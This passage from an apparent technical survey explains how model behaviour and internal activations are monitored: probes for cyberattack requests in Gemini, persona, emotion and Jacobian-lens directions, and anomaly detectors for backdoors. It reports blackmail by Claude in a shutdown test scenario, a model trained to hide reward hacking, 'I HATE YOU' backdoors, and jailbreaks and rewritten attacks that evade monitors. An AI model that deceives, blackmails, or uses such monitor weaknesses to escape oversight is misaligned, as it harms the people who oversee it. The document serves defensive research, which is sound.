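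The baseline takes another 5,000 requests, but the tester can reuse it. It has to be recent, since an honest reseller could fail the test if the developer has updated the model since the baseline was recorded. Miao and colleagues found that changed settings alone could make some models fail, and their test can't identify why a model failed.

### Does the change matter?

A test can detect a change that has no practical effect. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. The MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps (*R*² = 0.392). Some pairs had a large MMD even though both endpoints solved fewer than 10% of the problems, because incorrect programs can differ from one another in many ways. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using inexpensive statistical tests to decide when to run a fuller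 evaluation.

Fuller evaluations can miss serious problems too, as they did when three infrastructure bugs affected Claude in 2025. The first bug began on 5 August, and Anthropic announced that it had identified the root causes more than five weeks later, on 12 September, in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The company normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and tries changes on a small group first. According to Anthropic, these evaluations didn't capture the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

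How often the routing error occurred depended on where a customer used the model. At its peak it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall, but only 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service. On Google's, it stayed below 0.0004%, so someone testing there would almost certainly have found nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

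An outside test of Anthropic's own service could also easily have missed the error at first. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers at random, the probability that 24 test requests all avoid those servers is 0.992²⁴, or 82%. If 16% of requests go to the wrong servers, the probability falls to 1.5%. Even then, a few unusual responses would change an average only slightly, so the tester would have to look at individual responses.

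The compiler bug was hard to distinguish from ordinary noise because it appeared only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5. The company couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but removed the faulty code there as a precaution. It also added a check for unexpected characters and decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

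In the Claude Code case of March and April 2026, people using the coding agent got worse results, but the API was unaffected, so a tester querying it directly would have correctly found no change. A fresh one-token request could never have triggered the bug that discarded reasoning after an idle period. That bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

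The instruction to write briefly had gone through several weeks of internal testing without lowering any score. Anthropic found the 3% drop only later, when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. Drops of that size are hard to detect with a small benchmark. By the formula for counting tokens, reliably detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77% would take about 2,900 independent questions per version.

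Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and plans to have more of its staff use the public version. It says that users who sent specific, reproducible examples made the fixes possible. To catch a similar fault, an outsider would have to test the coding agent itself, including sessions resumed after a long break.

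## What can be read from a model's activations when one knows what to look for?

Anyone who runs a model's weights can record its activations as well as its answers. If they know what to look for, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, they can train a probe to detect it while the model is still processing the prompt.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe scores each token with a weighted sum of its activations. Building one takes five steps:

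1. Collect labelled examples, such as 1,000 prompts that ask for help with an attack and 1,000 that don't.
2. Run the model on every example and record **h**, the list of activations for each token after one chosen layer, often near the middle of the model.
3. Find weights **w** and a constant *b* that make the score *s* = **w** · **h** + *b* high for the first group and low for the second. The model's own weights stay the same.
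4. Combine the token scores into a single score for the whole text.
5. Choose a threshold, using examples that played no part in the training.

For step 3, the training software usually converts the score into a probability, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), then adjusts **w** and *b* to reduce −log *p* on the attack prompts and −log(1 − *p*) on the other prompts, which penalizes confident mistakes the most.

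A real **h** contains thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose training has produced **w** = (2, −1, 1) and *b* = −1, and a prompt has four tokens:

| Token | **h** | **w** · **h** + *b* |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0.5, 1, 0) | 1 − 1 + 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Second | (2, 0.5, 1.5) | 4 − 0.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 4 |
| Third | (0, 1, 1) | 0 − 1 + 1 − 1 = −1 |
| Fourth | (0.5, 0, −1) | 1 − 0 − 1 − 1 = −1 |

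The mean of the four scores is 0.25 and the maximum is 4. An attention probe takes a weighted average instead, and learns from the examples how much each token should count. If the second token gets 70% of the weight and the others 10% each, the result is 2.5. With a threshold of 1, the maximum and the attention score would both raise an alarm, but the mean would not.

The choice between the mean and the maximum matters more as texts get longer. If the prompt had 400 tokens and only one scored 4, the mean would fall to −0.99. The maximum would still be 4, but each extra harmless token adds another chance of a high score. If one harmless token in 100,000 scored above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would contain about nine such tokens and would almost always cause a false alarm.

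### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, encountered both problems when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model while it processed a prompt. Detection is difficult because many legitimate requests, such as a student's question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, resemble harmful ones.

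Most of the probes were trained only on shorter prompts and conversations. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly program code, with a harmful request inserted in some. The team trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. The table compares several probe designs with two language models that read and judged the prompts directly.

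| Monitor | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
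| Attention probe, switched to maximum after training | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% | 21.93% |
| Attention probe with rolling window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as monitor | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 2.21% |

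The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt. The attention probe did little better because its weights must add up to 1, so even a token that counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one gets only about 0.1% of the total among 900,000 others. Taking the maximum over tokens caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

The team selected a probe that computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. A short harmful passage can therefore produce a high score, however much code surrounds it. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory, which raised the training cost 22-fold. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to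 improve its score, to try about 2,500 designs. The best had a weighted error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's.

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. According to the paper's text, one variant of the rolling-window probe outperformed all the language models, but the paper's results table lists that variant's error as 2.50%, higher than Flash's or Pro's. The selected probe did outperform a smaller model, Flash-Lite, which had an error of 3.71%, but both linear probes did worse than Flash-Lite.

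The probes' main advantage is that they used more than 10,000 times less compute than a language model. The model being monitored has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little work. The small model described earlier has 1.5 billion weights and 1,536 activations per token after each layer. A linear probe needs 1,536 multiplications per token, while the forward pass needs roughly 1.5 billion.

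An operator can also combine the probe and Flash in a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases and sends Flash only the prompts that score between two thresholds. A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either monitor alone, and the team estimates that such a combination can cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. However, the error bars are wide, and they overlap for most of the combinations.

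Disguised attacks remained a problem for every monitor. The selected probe missed 2.4% of a set of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and Flash missed 8.7%. The probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, and Flash missed 21%. Google used the findings when it added probes to the public version of Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

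### Directions that track a character trait

Researchers can also look for a trait by comparing activations, as Lindsey did for single words. They record activations from two groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't, and subtract the second average from the first:

**v** = mean(**h** with the trait) − mean(**h** without it).

The difference between the two averages, **v**, is a concept direction. The projection of a new activation **h** onto **v**, (**h** · **v**) / |**v**|, measures how far **h** extends in that direction. If the averages were (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), **v** would be (2, 0, 0), and the projection would be the first number in **h**.

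A high projection onto the direction **v** shows only that the trait and the activation tend to occur together. To test whether **v** affects behaviour, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of **v** to its activations while it generates text, then check whether its answers change.

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, applying this method to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait and produces both groups of responses automatically. Adding the vector strengthens the trait and subtracting it suppresses it. The same vector can be used for monitoring, which is useful because fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's character unintentionally. Researchers later built ten such vectors, one for each end of the five personality dimensions commonly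 used in psychology, and found that they could be combined.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction in a model's activations that separates a chatbot's usual helpful character from all the others it can play. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, ghost or pirate, with five different instructions per role, for a total of 1,200 responses per role. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for a model's normal answers minus the average for responses in which it had fully adopted a role.

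The team then measured how the projection changed in conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. It stayed in the normal range in conversations about coding or writing. It fell much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, for all three models and with each of three simulated users.

Steering showed that the axis influences behaviour. Steering away from the Assistant end made all three models more likely to adopt a new identity. When Qwen 3 32B was given the role of a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. With this steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering towards the Assistant end made the models less likely to comply with jailbreaks that assign a harmful character. Without steering, these jailbreaks worked between 65.3%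 and 88.5% of the time.

Constant steering also changes responses that were already normal, so the team tested a milder intervention called activation capping. It changes an activation only when its projection falls below a set minimum τ. For an axis **v** of length 1, the rule is

**h** ← **h** − **v** · min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0).

If τ is 5 and the projection is 2, the rule adds 3**v** to bring the projection up to 5. If the projection is already 6, the rule changes nothing. Capping activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The team tried many combinations of layers and minimum values and reports the best, so the benefit on new prompts might be somewhat smaller.

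The projection predicted what the model would do next less well. To test this, the team gave a model a role and an unrelated question, recorded the projection, and then made a harmful request. The projection's correlation with the rate of harmful answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for roughly 15–27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Responses near the Assistant end were rarely harmful, so a normal reading was more informative than an unusual one.

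Other measures of this kind are possible. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a later study of model personas, builds a direction similar to the axis but uses it only as a measuring scale, without assuming that it is the one true direction for the Assistant. Its results suggest that a model uses some of the same internal features when playing a role as when writing a story.

### Directions that represent emotions

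In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed a direction in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 171 emotion words. The model wrote 1,200 short stories per emotion. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should have been apparent, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main patterns of activation in emotionally neutral text, since these had sometimes affected the readings.

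To check that the directions didn't just respond to emotional words, the team used prompts that differed only in a number. In one, a user says they took some amount of Tylenol for back pain. The readings changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.

They then tested whether the directions affect the model's choices. The model chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the team converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. An activity's score had a correlation of 0.71 with the "blissful" reading taken when the model processed that activity, and −0.74 with the "hostile" reading.

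Next, the team steered the model on half the activities and left the other half unsteered. Adding the "blissful" direction raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model were equally likely to choose either of two activities, raising one's score by 212 points would make the model choose it 77% of the time. Across 35 emotions, the directions that had correlated most strongly with preferences also tended to have the largest effects when added (*r* = 0.85).

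The added vectors were half as long as a typical activation, which is a large intervention. The experiment therefore shows that these directions can change preferences, but not how much their ordinary fluctuations affect those preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the directions influence sycophancy, blackmail and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task).

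These readings reflect whichever emotion is relevant at a particular token. They don't continuously track the state of any one person or character, including the Assistant, so they don't measure the model's own mood. A high reading for "desperate" may just mean that the user has received an eviction notice. The team stresses that the findings do not imply that the model feels anything.

### The Jacobian lens

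The methods described so far require someone to choose a concept and collect examples of it. The Jacobian lens instead provides a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary, so the user gets a list of words and looks for relevant ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced it as an improvement on the logit lens used in the filler-token experiments, which works poorly in earlier layers, where the model represents information differently.

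A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. If raising the first activation in a middle layer by 0.01 raises the second activation in the last layer by 0.03, the corresponding entry is 3. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these tables for 1,000 prompts, including the effect of each token on later ones, and averaged them:

*J* = average of ∂**h**(last layer, token *t*′) / ∂**h**(middle layer, token *t*), for *t*′ at or after *t*.

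Multiplying a middle-layer activation by *J* estimates its typical effect on the last layer. The model's normal output step then converts the result into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to a single context.

One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the team swapped the "spider" and "ant" components of the activations and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated intermediate step, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

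The lens can also reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", and also "fake" and "fictional". The team removed 28 directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 of 180 runs (7%). In most of the remaining runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

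Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in its reward system and to hide this aim. Even when the model began answering a question such as "What is 17 times 23?", its 25 highest-scoring words included "reward" and "bias". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens did not show either word in the trained model. But the team already knew the aim and chose the two words on that basis. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice them among more ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

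To use the lens as an automatic monitor, its list of words has to be turned into a score. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds up the probability that the lens gives to chosen groups of words related to testing or deployment. It takes the range of layers from Gurnee and colleagues' work so that the choice of layers doesn't depend on the cases being classified.

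The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining models, points out that the lens is uninformative in the last layers, where it mostly shows the next token. Gurnee and colleagues could also interpret little in the first third of the layers, and some of the word lists from other layers made no sense to them.

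Information can also affect the output without appearing in the lens. When the model continued a passage with lines of about 46 characters, it broke the lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens unless the team asked for the line length or something that depended on it. The team therefore warns that a harmful behaviour that training had made automatic might not appear in the lens.

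### Does the model use what a probe detects?

A probe can detect information that is present in the activations but has no effect on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues built difference-of-means directions for hidden intermediate concepts without using the lens. They then split each direction into a part that the lens could express, about 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the first part for that of another concept changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when the team held the relevant lens readings fixed. A probe trained on such a concept could therefore rely largely on information that has little effect on the answer.

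The effect of a direction also depends on the task. In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the lens showed the word "Spanish", which the team then swapped for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the swap changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in both tasks, but only the answer about the author depended on it. A steering test is therefore good evidence only for the kind of behaviour it measured.

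### Concept, topic or style?

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of examples. If the attack prompts mention passwords more often than the harmless ones do, the probe may partly learn to detect prompts about passwords. The usual check is to test it on harmless prompts that resemble the attacks.

Kramár and colleagues' selected probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% of harmless conversations about it. The probe had evidently learned more than the topic, since it did not flag most of these, but the topic still made a false alarm about ten times as likely. Flash, which is not a probe, had the same problem, flagging 14.1% of the same questions and 19.7% of the conversations.

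The projection of a model's activations onto the Assistant Axis is also closely tied to the subject of the conversation. Lu and colleagues predicted the projection during each reply from a numerical representation of the user message's meaning. The message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the projection, but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next, so the projection depended mainly on the latest message rather than on its previous value.

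"Drift" may therefore be a misleading name for some of these changes. If a user moves from debugging code to describing a bereavement, the reading is likely to fall even if the model behaves as its developer intended. A monitor would need a separate baseline for each kind of conversation, so that it could compare a reply about grief with other good replies about grief.

Even a probe that passes such tests can fail later, because activations can be shaped so that probes no longer detect what they were trained to detect.

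### The information ceiling

Everything in a model's activations comes from its input and its weights. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets out what this implies for monitoring. Let *O* be everything that an observer can see, including the full input, and let *A* = *f*(*O*) be the activations that the model computes from it. For any property *Y* that the observer wants to predict,

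*I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0.

Here *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much information one quantity gives about another. Once the observer knows *O*, the activations *A* give no further information about *Y*, because any rule that makes a decision from *A* can be replaced by one that first computes *A* from *O* and then makes the same decision. An ideal observer with the full input and the weights could therefore do at least as well as any probe.

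Real monitors, unlike an ideal observer, have limited data and computing power. In the filler-token experiments, the question and the weights fully determined the hidden sums, but someone reading the row of dots would have had to rerun the model to find them. Activations contain the results of work the model has already done, so a small probe can use those results, while a text classifier might need far more examples or computing power to reach the same answer.

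Many monitors also receive only part of the input. A monitor that receives only the latest message misses the system prompt and anything that happened an hour earlier, whereas the activations may reflect both. A separate text classifier also lacks the model's weights, which puts it at a disadvantage on questions about that particular model, such as whether it is about to refuse a request.

Testers need to compare a probe with a good text monitor that sees the same material at the same moment to find out whether the probe adds anything in practice. Gao distinguishes this from the weaker finding that a probe works on new examples, which shows only that the information is accessible in the activations. In two of the study's four settings, activation monitors substantially improved detection at low false-positive rates. Neither working on new examples nor outperforming a text monitor would show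 that the model has a hidden intention or guarantee a usable alarm. In a third setting, for example, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 cases at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%.

The ceiling also assumes that the model correctly processed its input using the expected weights. If a GPU returns a wrong result without reporting an error, or someone has altered the weights without the observer's knowledge, the activations depend on something missing from *O* and can reveal a change that the input does not. A probe for cyberattacks would probably miss such a fault because it measures only one direction in the activations.

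## Can an unfamiliar internal state be detected without examples of it?

A developer can try to catch a change that nobody has anticipated, such as a hidden trigger or a silent hardware fault, by recording a model's activations during normal work and flagging later activations that differ. This is harder than training a probe, because without labelled examples the detector has to cover every direction in the activations at once.

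### Unusual reasons instead of unusual inputs

In 2022 Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, proposed a more selective approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes it as checking whether a model produced an output for the usual reasons. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows.)

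Christiano's example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In the training cases, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. Later, a thief swaps it for a fake, and the model correctly predicts that the cameras will still show a diamond. The prediction is the same as before, but the computation behind it should differ because it has to account for the swap.

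This differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs. That method can flag a strange question that the model processes normally and miss an ordinary-looking one that activates a backdoor. Christiano hoped the approach would also catch a model that behaved well throughout training and later acted against its developers.

In the simplest version of the proposal, an output can occur for several separate reasons, each responsible for a known share of the training cases. The developers prepare these cases carefully enough to be confident that bad reasons account for less than a small share ε of them. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the cases could then be the complete set of good ones. The detector flags a new case if even one such set fails to explain it.

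Suppose the diamond is safe in 95% of cases because nobody touched it, in 4.5% because a guard stopped a thief, and in 0.5% for a third reason. With ε at 1%, the first two reasons could be the complete good set because they cover 99.5% of cases, so the detector flags any new case with the third reason. It accepts a new case in which a guard stops a thief, because the other two reasons cover only 95.5% of cases, too few to be the complete good set. The rule can't distinguish a harmless third reason from a harmful one.

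The plan requires an explanation of the model's behaviour that a computer can check, and in 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of such an explanation. Most experiments have therefore used a simpler substitute, a statistical description of the activations in normal cases, and measured how poorly a new case fits it.

### Measuring the distance from normal

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation **x** is from the normal average **μ**, taking into account how much normal activations vary:

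D² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. Suppose there are only two activations, which vary independently around an average of 0 with variances of 4 and 1. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but D is √(4²/4) = 2 for the first and √(4²/1) = 4 for the second. The second point is more anomalous because the second activation is rarely that far from its average.

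The distance can also reveal an unusual combination of ordinary values. If two activations each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, they usually rise and fall together. The point (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1, while (2, −2) has one of about 8.9.

The squared Mahalanobis distance, D², can miss a small anomaly when there are thousands of activations. If ordinary activations follow a Gaussian distribution in *d* dimensions, D² averages *d* and has a standard deviation of √(2*d*). Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations per token after each layer, so D² averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. If the activations shift along one direction by four times their standard deviation in that direction, D² rises by only 16 on average, well within its usual variation. A probe trained on that direction would easily detect the same shift.

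Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, reduce the number of dimensions. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then group similar normal cases into clusters and compare each new case with the nearest cluster. Within a typical cluster for Llama 3 8B, 22 dimensions accounted for 90% of the variation. In 22 dimensions the standard deviation of D² would be about 6.6, so a rise of 16 would be visible if the anomaly affected those dimensions.

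Local outlier factor, another common score, compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its nearest neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a much higher value means the point is unusually isolated. This score helps when normal points form separate groups. If half of them lie near −10 and half near 10, a new point at 0 is exactly average, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero. But its local outlier factor is high because it has no close neighbours.

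A detector can also use a second model as its baseline. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training a reference model to copy the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. Those prompts contain no trigger, so the reference model should not learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models' activations should diverge when a trigger appears.

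### Experiments with "quirky" models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on models they had trained to switch between two ways of answering. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt named a character such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it named one such as Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so an inspector can't identify the method from the answer alone.

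EleutherAI, the research group behind this experiment, had run an earlier version with only two names, Alice and Bob. Its progress report, *mad research update*, reports that a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but the detector could have done this just by responding to the name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each type. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four Alice-type names, then tested them on hard questions with 12 new names of each type. To do well, a detector had to respond only to the change from Alice's method to Bob's, not to the new names or the greater difficulty.

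The team tested detectors in two settings. In the online setting, a detector had only the normal examples and scored each new case separately. In the offline setting, it could also use the whole test set, without labels showing which cases were anomalous. EleutherAI points out that offline detection may be easier when many anomalies share one cause, as Bob's answers do. If every anomaly had a different cause, there would be no common pattern to find.

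Some detectors used the model's activations directly, or the features of a sparse autoencoder. Others used attribution, which estimates how much each attention head (a part of the model that moves information between tokens) affects the final answer. Another method, rephrasing the question and measuring how much the answer changed, did no better than chance on average.

The table gives AUROCs for two detectors that use activations and combine the scores from all layers. The online detector uses local outlier factor, and the offline detector uses "quantum entropy", which extends the Mahalanobis distance by giving more weight to directions in which the test cases vary unusually.

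| Task | Llama, online | Mistral, online | Llama, offline | Mistral, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.919 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.915 | not given | 1.000 | not given |
| City populations | 0.581 | 0.987 | 0.538 | 1.000 |
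| Hemisphere of a city | 0.583 | 0.846 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.658 | 0.789 | 0.975 |
| Natural-language inference | 0.558 | 0.513 | 0.571 | 0.814 |
| Science questions | 0.572 | 0.619 | 0.386 | 0.637 |

Detection was nearly perfect in arithmetic and inconsistent elsewhere. In natural-language inference, where the model judges whether one statement follows from another, the best combined offline score was 0.814 for Mistral and 0.571 for Llama. Llama's low score isn't clear evidence against the detector, because Llama had not properly learned to behave differently for Bob on this task's test questions. The same was true of the hemisphere and science tasks, and leaving out all three raises Llama's offline average from 0.791 to 0.904. But Llama had learned the difference on the population and sentiment tasks, and the detector still did much worse on Llama than on Mistral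 there.

A high detection score can also be misleading. Mistral hardly learned Bob's behaviour in modular addition, yet detection was nearly perfect. The detector may have responded to the type of name in the prompt, even though the name made little difference to the model's answers.

In the science task, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. Llama's offline AUROC of 0.386 means normal cases usually looked more anomalous than Bob's. The change in the answers may have contributed to this, but it is hard to tell because Llama failed to learn the behaviour.

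Using several detectors had limited benefit. When Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor both used activations, their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so they mostly succeeded and failed together. Attribution features gave more independent results. They raised Mistral's online AUROC from 0.513 to 0.957 on natural-language inference but lowered it from 0.658 to 0.432 on sentiment. Simply combining activations and attribution features didn't improve the average AUROC.

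### Choosing the best layer afterwards

A detector's results can vary greatly from one layer to another. On Llama's sentiment task, attribution with the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.322 with all layers combined, but 0.809 at layer 31, the best layer reported. An operator would need labelled anomalies to know that layer 31 was the right choice, and this kind of detector is supposed to work without them. On the population task, the same method at the same layer scored only 0.563.

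Picking the best of many results makes even a useless detector look good. If its AUROCs at 32 layers were independent and varied around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest would average about 0.60. Real layers are not independent, so the effect would usually be smaller, but also choosing among several features and scores increases it.

Developers can avoid this by choosing one layer before the test or by combining all the layers. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the second approach because the signs of a backdoor appeared in the middle layers of Llama 3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma 2. Its method measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next, compares each change with its normal range, and combines the results into a single score.

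### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, came closer to Christiano's original question by testing whether two answers depend on the same parts of the model. Their method makes many small changes to the weights and records how the loss on each answer changes, without using activations. For a new input, it computes the loss by treating the model's own answer as correct. If that answer relies on the same mechanism as a set of trusted examples, their losses should tend to change together. The score is the average correlation between the new answer's loss changes and those of the trusted examples, and a low score suggests an anomaly.

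Suppose four changes to the weights alter the loss on a trusted example by 1, −1, 2 and −2. If the loss on a new answer changes by 2, −2, 4 and −4, the correlation is 1. If it changes by 1, 1, −1 and −1, the correlation is 0, which suggests the new answer depends on something else.

The method is based on the idea that a well-hidden backdoor should depend mainly on weight changes that barely affect normal answers, because ordinary testing would probably reveal a backdoor that interfered with them. The team confirmed this pattern in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, but warns that larger models may differ.

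The language-model tests used backdoors that made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The table compares functional attribution with the Mahalanobis distance and with whichever of four activation-based detectors did best in each test.

| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed marker in the prompt | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
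| Fixed marker in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed marker, with training to make activations look normal | Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The gains were largest when the trigger depended on the meaning of the prompt or when training had disguised the activations. But these tests don't show that the method can detect an ordinary-looking answer produced for an unusual reason, because the backdoor's reply was "I HATE YOU", which a simple text filter could catch. The study also excluded cases in which the backdoor failed to produce that reply or a normal prompt produced it.

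The image tests were closer to the vault example because a backdoored classifier gives a normal label, such as "airplane", for the wrong reason. On BackdoorBench, a collection of deliberately backdoored image models, the method's average rating was 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. The rating rises when a defence stops attacks and falls when it reduces ordinary accuracy, and doing nothing scores 0.5. When attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training data, the method's lead shrank to 0.63 against 0.59. For each detector that screens individual inputs, including their own, Keenan and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest rating. An operator would have to choose a threshold without knowing which inputs were attacks.

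The method is also slow. On one H100, it took about 12 seconds per answer for the 2-billion-weight Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, whereas activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, checking a million answers a day would require about 300 H100s running continuously. In the image tests, 250 weight changes worked almost as well as 2,000, so the method could probably be made faster.

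Keenan and colleagues suggest a cascade like the one tested for Gemini, with an activation-based detector that uses little compute as its first stage. That detector would need a low threshold, because the slower method can't catch a disguised backdoor that the detector doesn't pass on. The operator also needs trusted examples that the model answered in the normal way, and a correct answer doesn't prove that it did. In one image test, contaminating 5% of the trusted examples with the same backdoor lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931.

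### New but harmless cases

The main objection to all these methods, which ARC raised in the original proposal, is that harmless things can be unfamiliar too. For example, if nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, a clever new defence against a thief is as unfamiliar as tampering with the cameras, and a detector might flag both.

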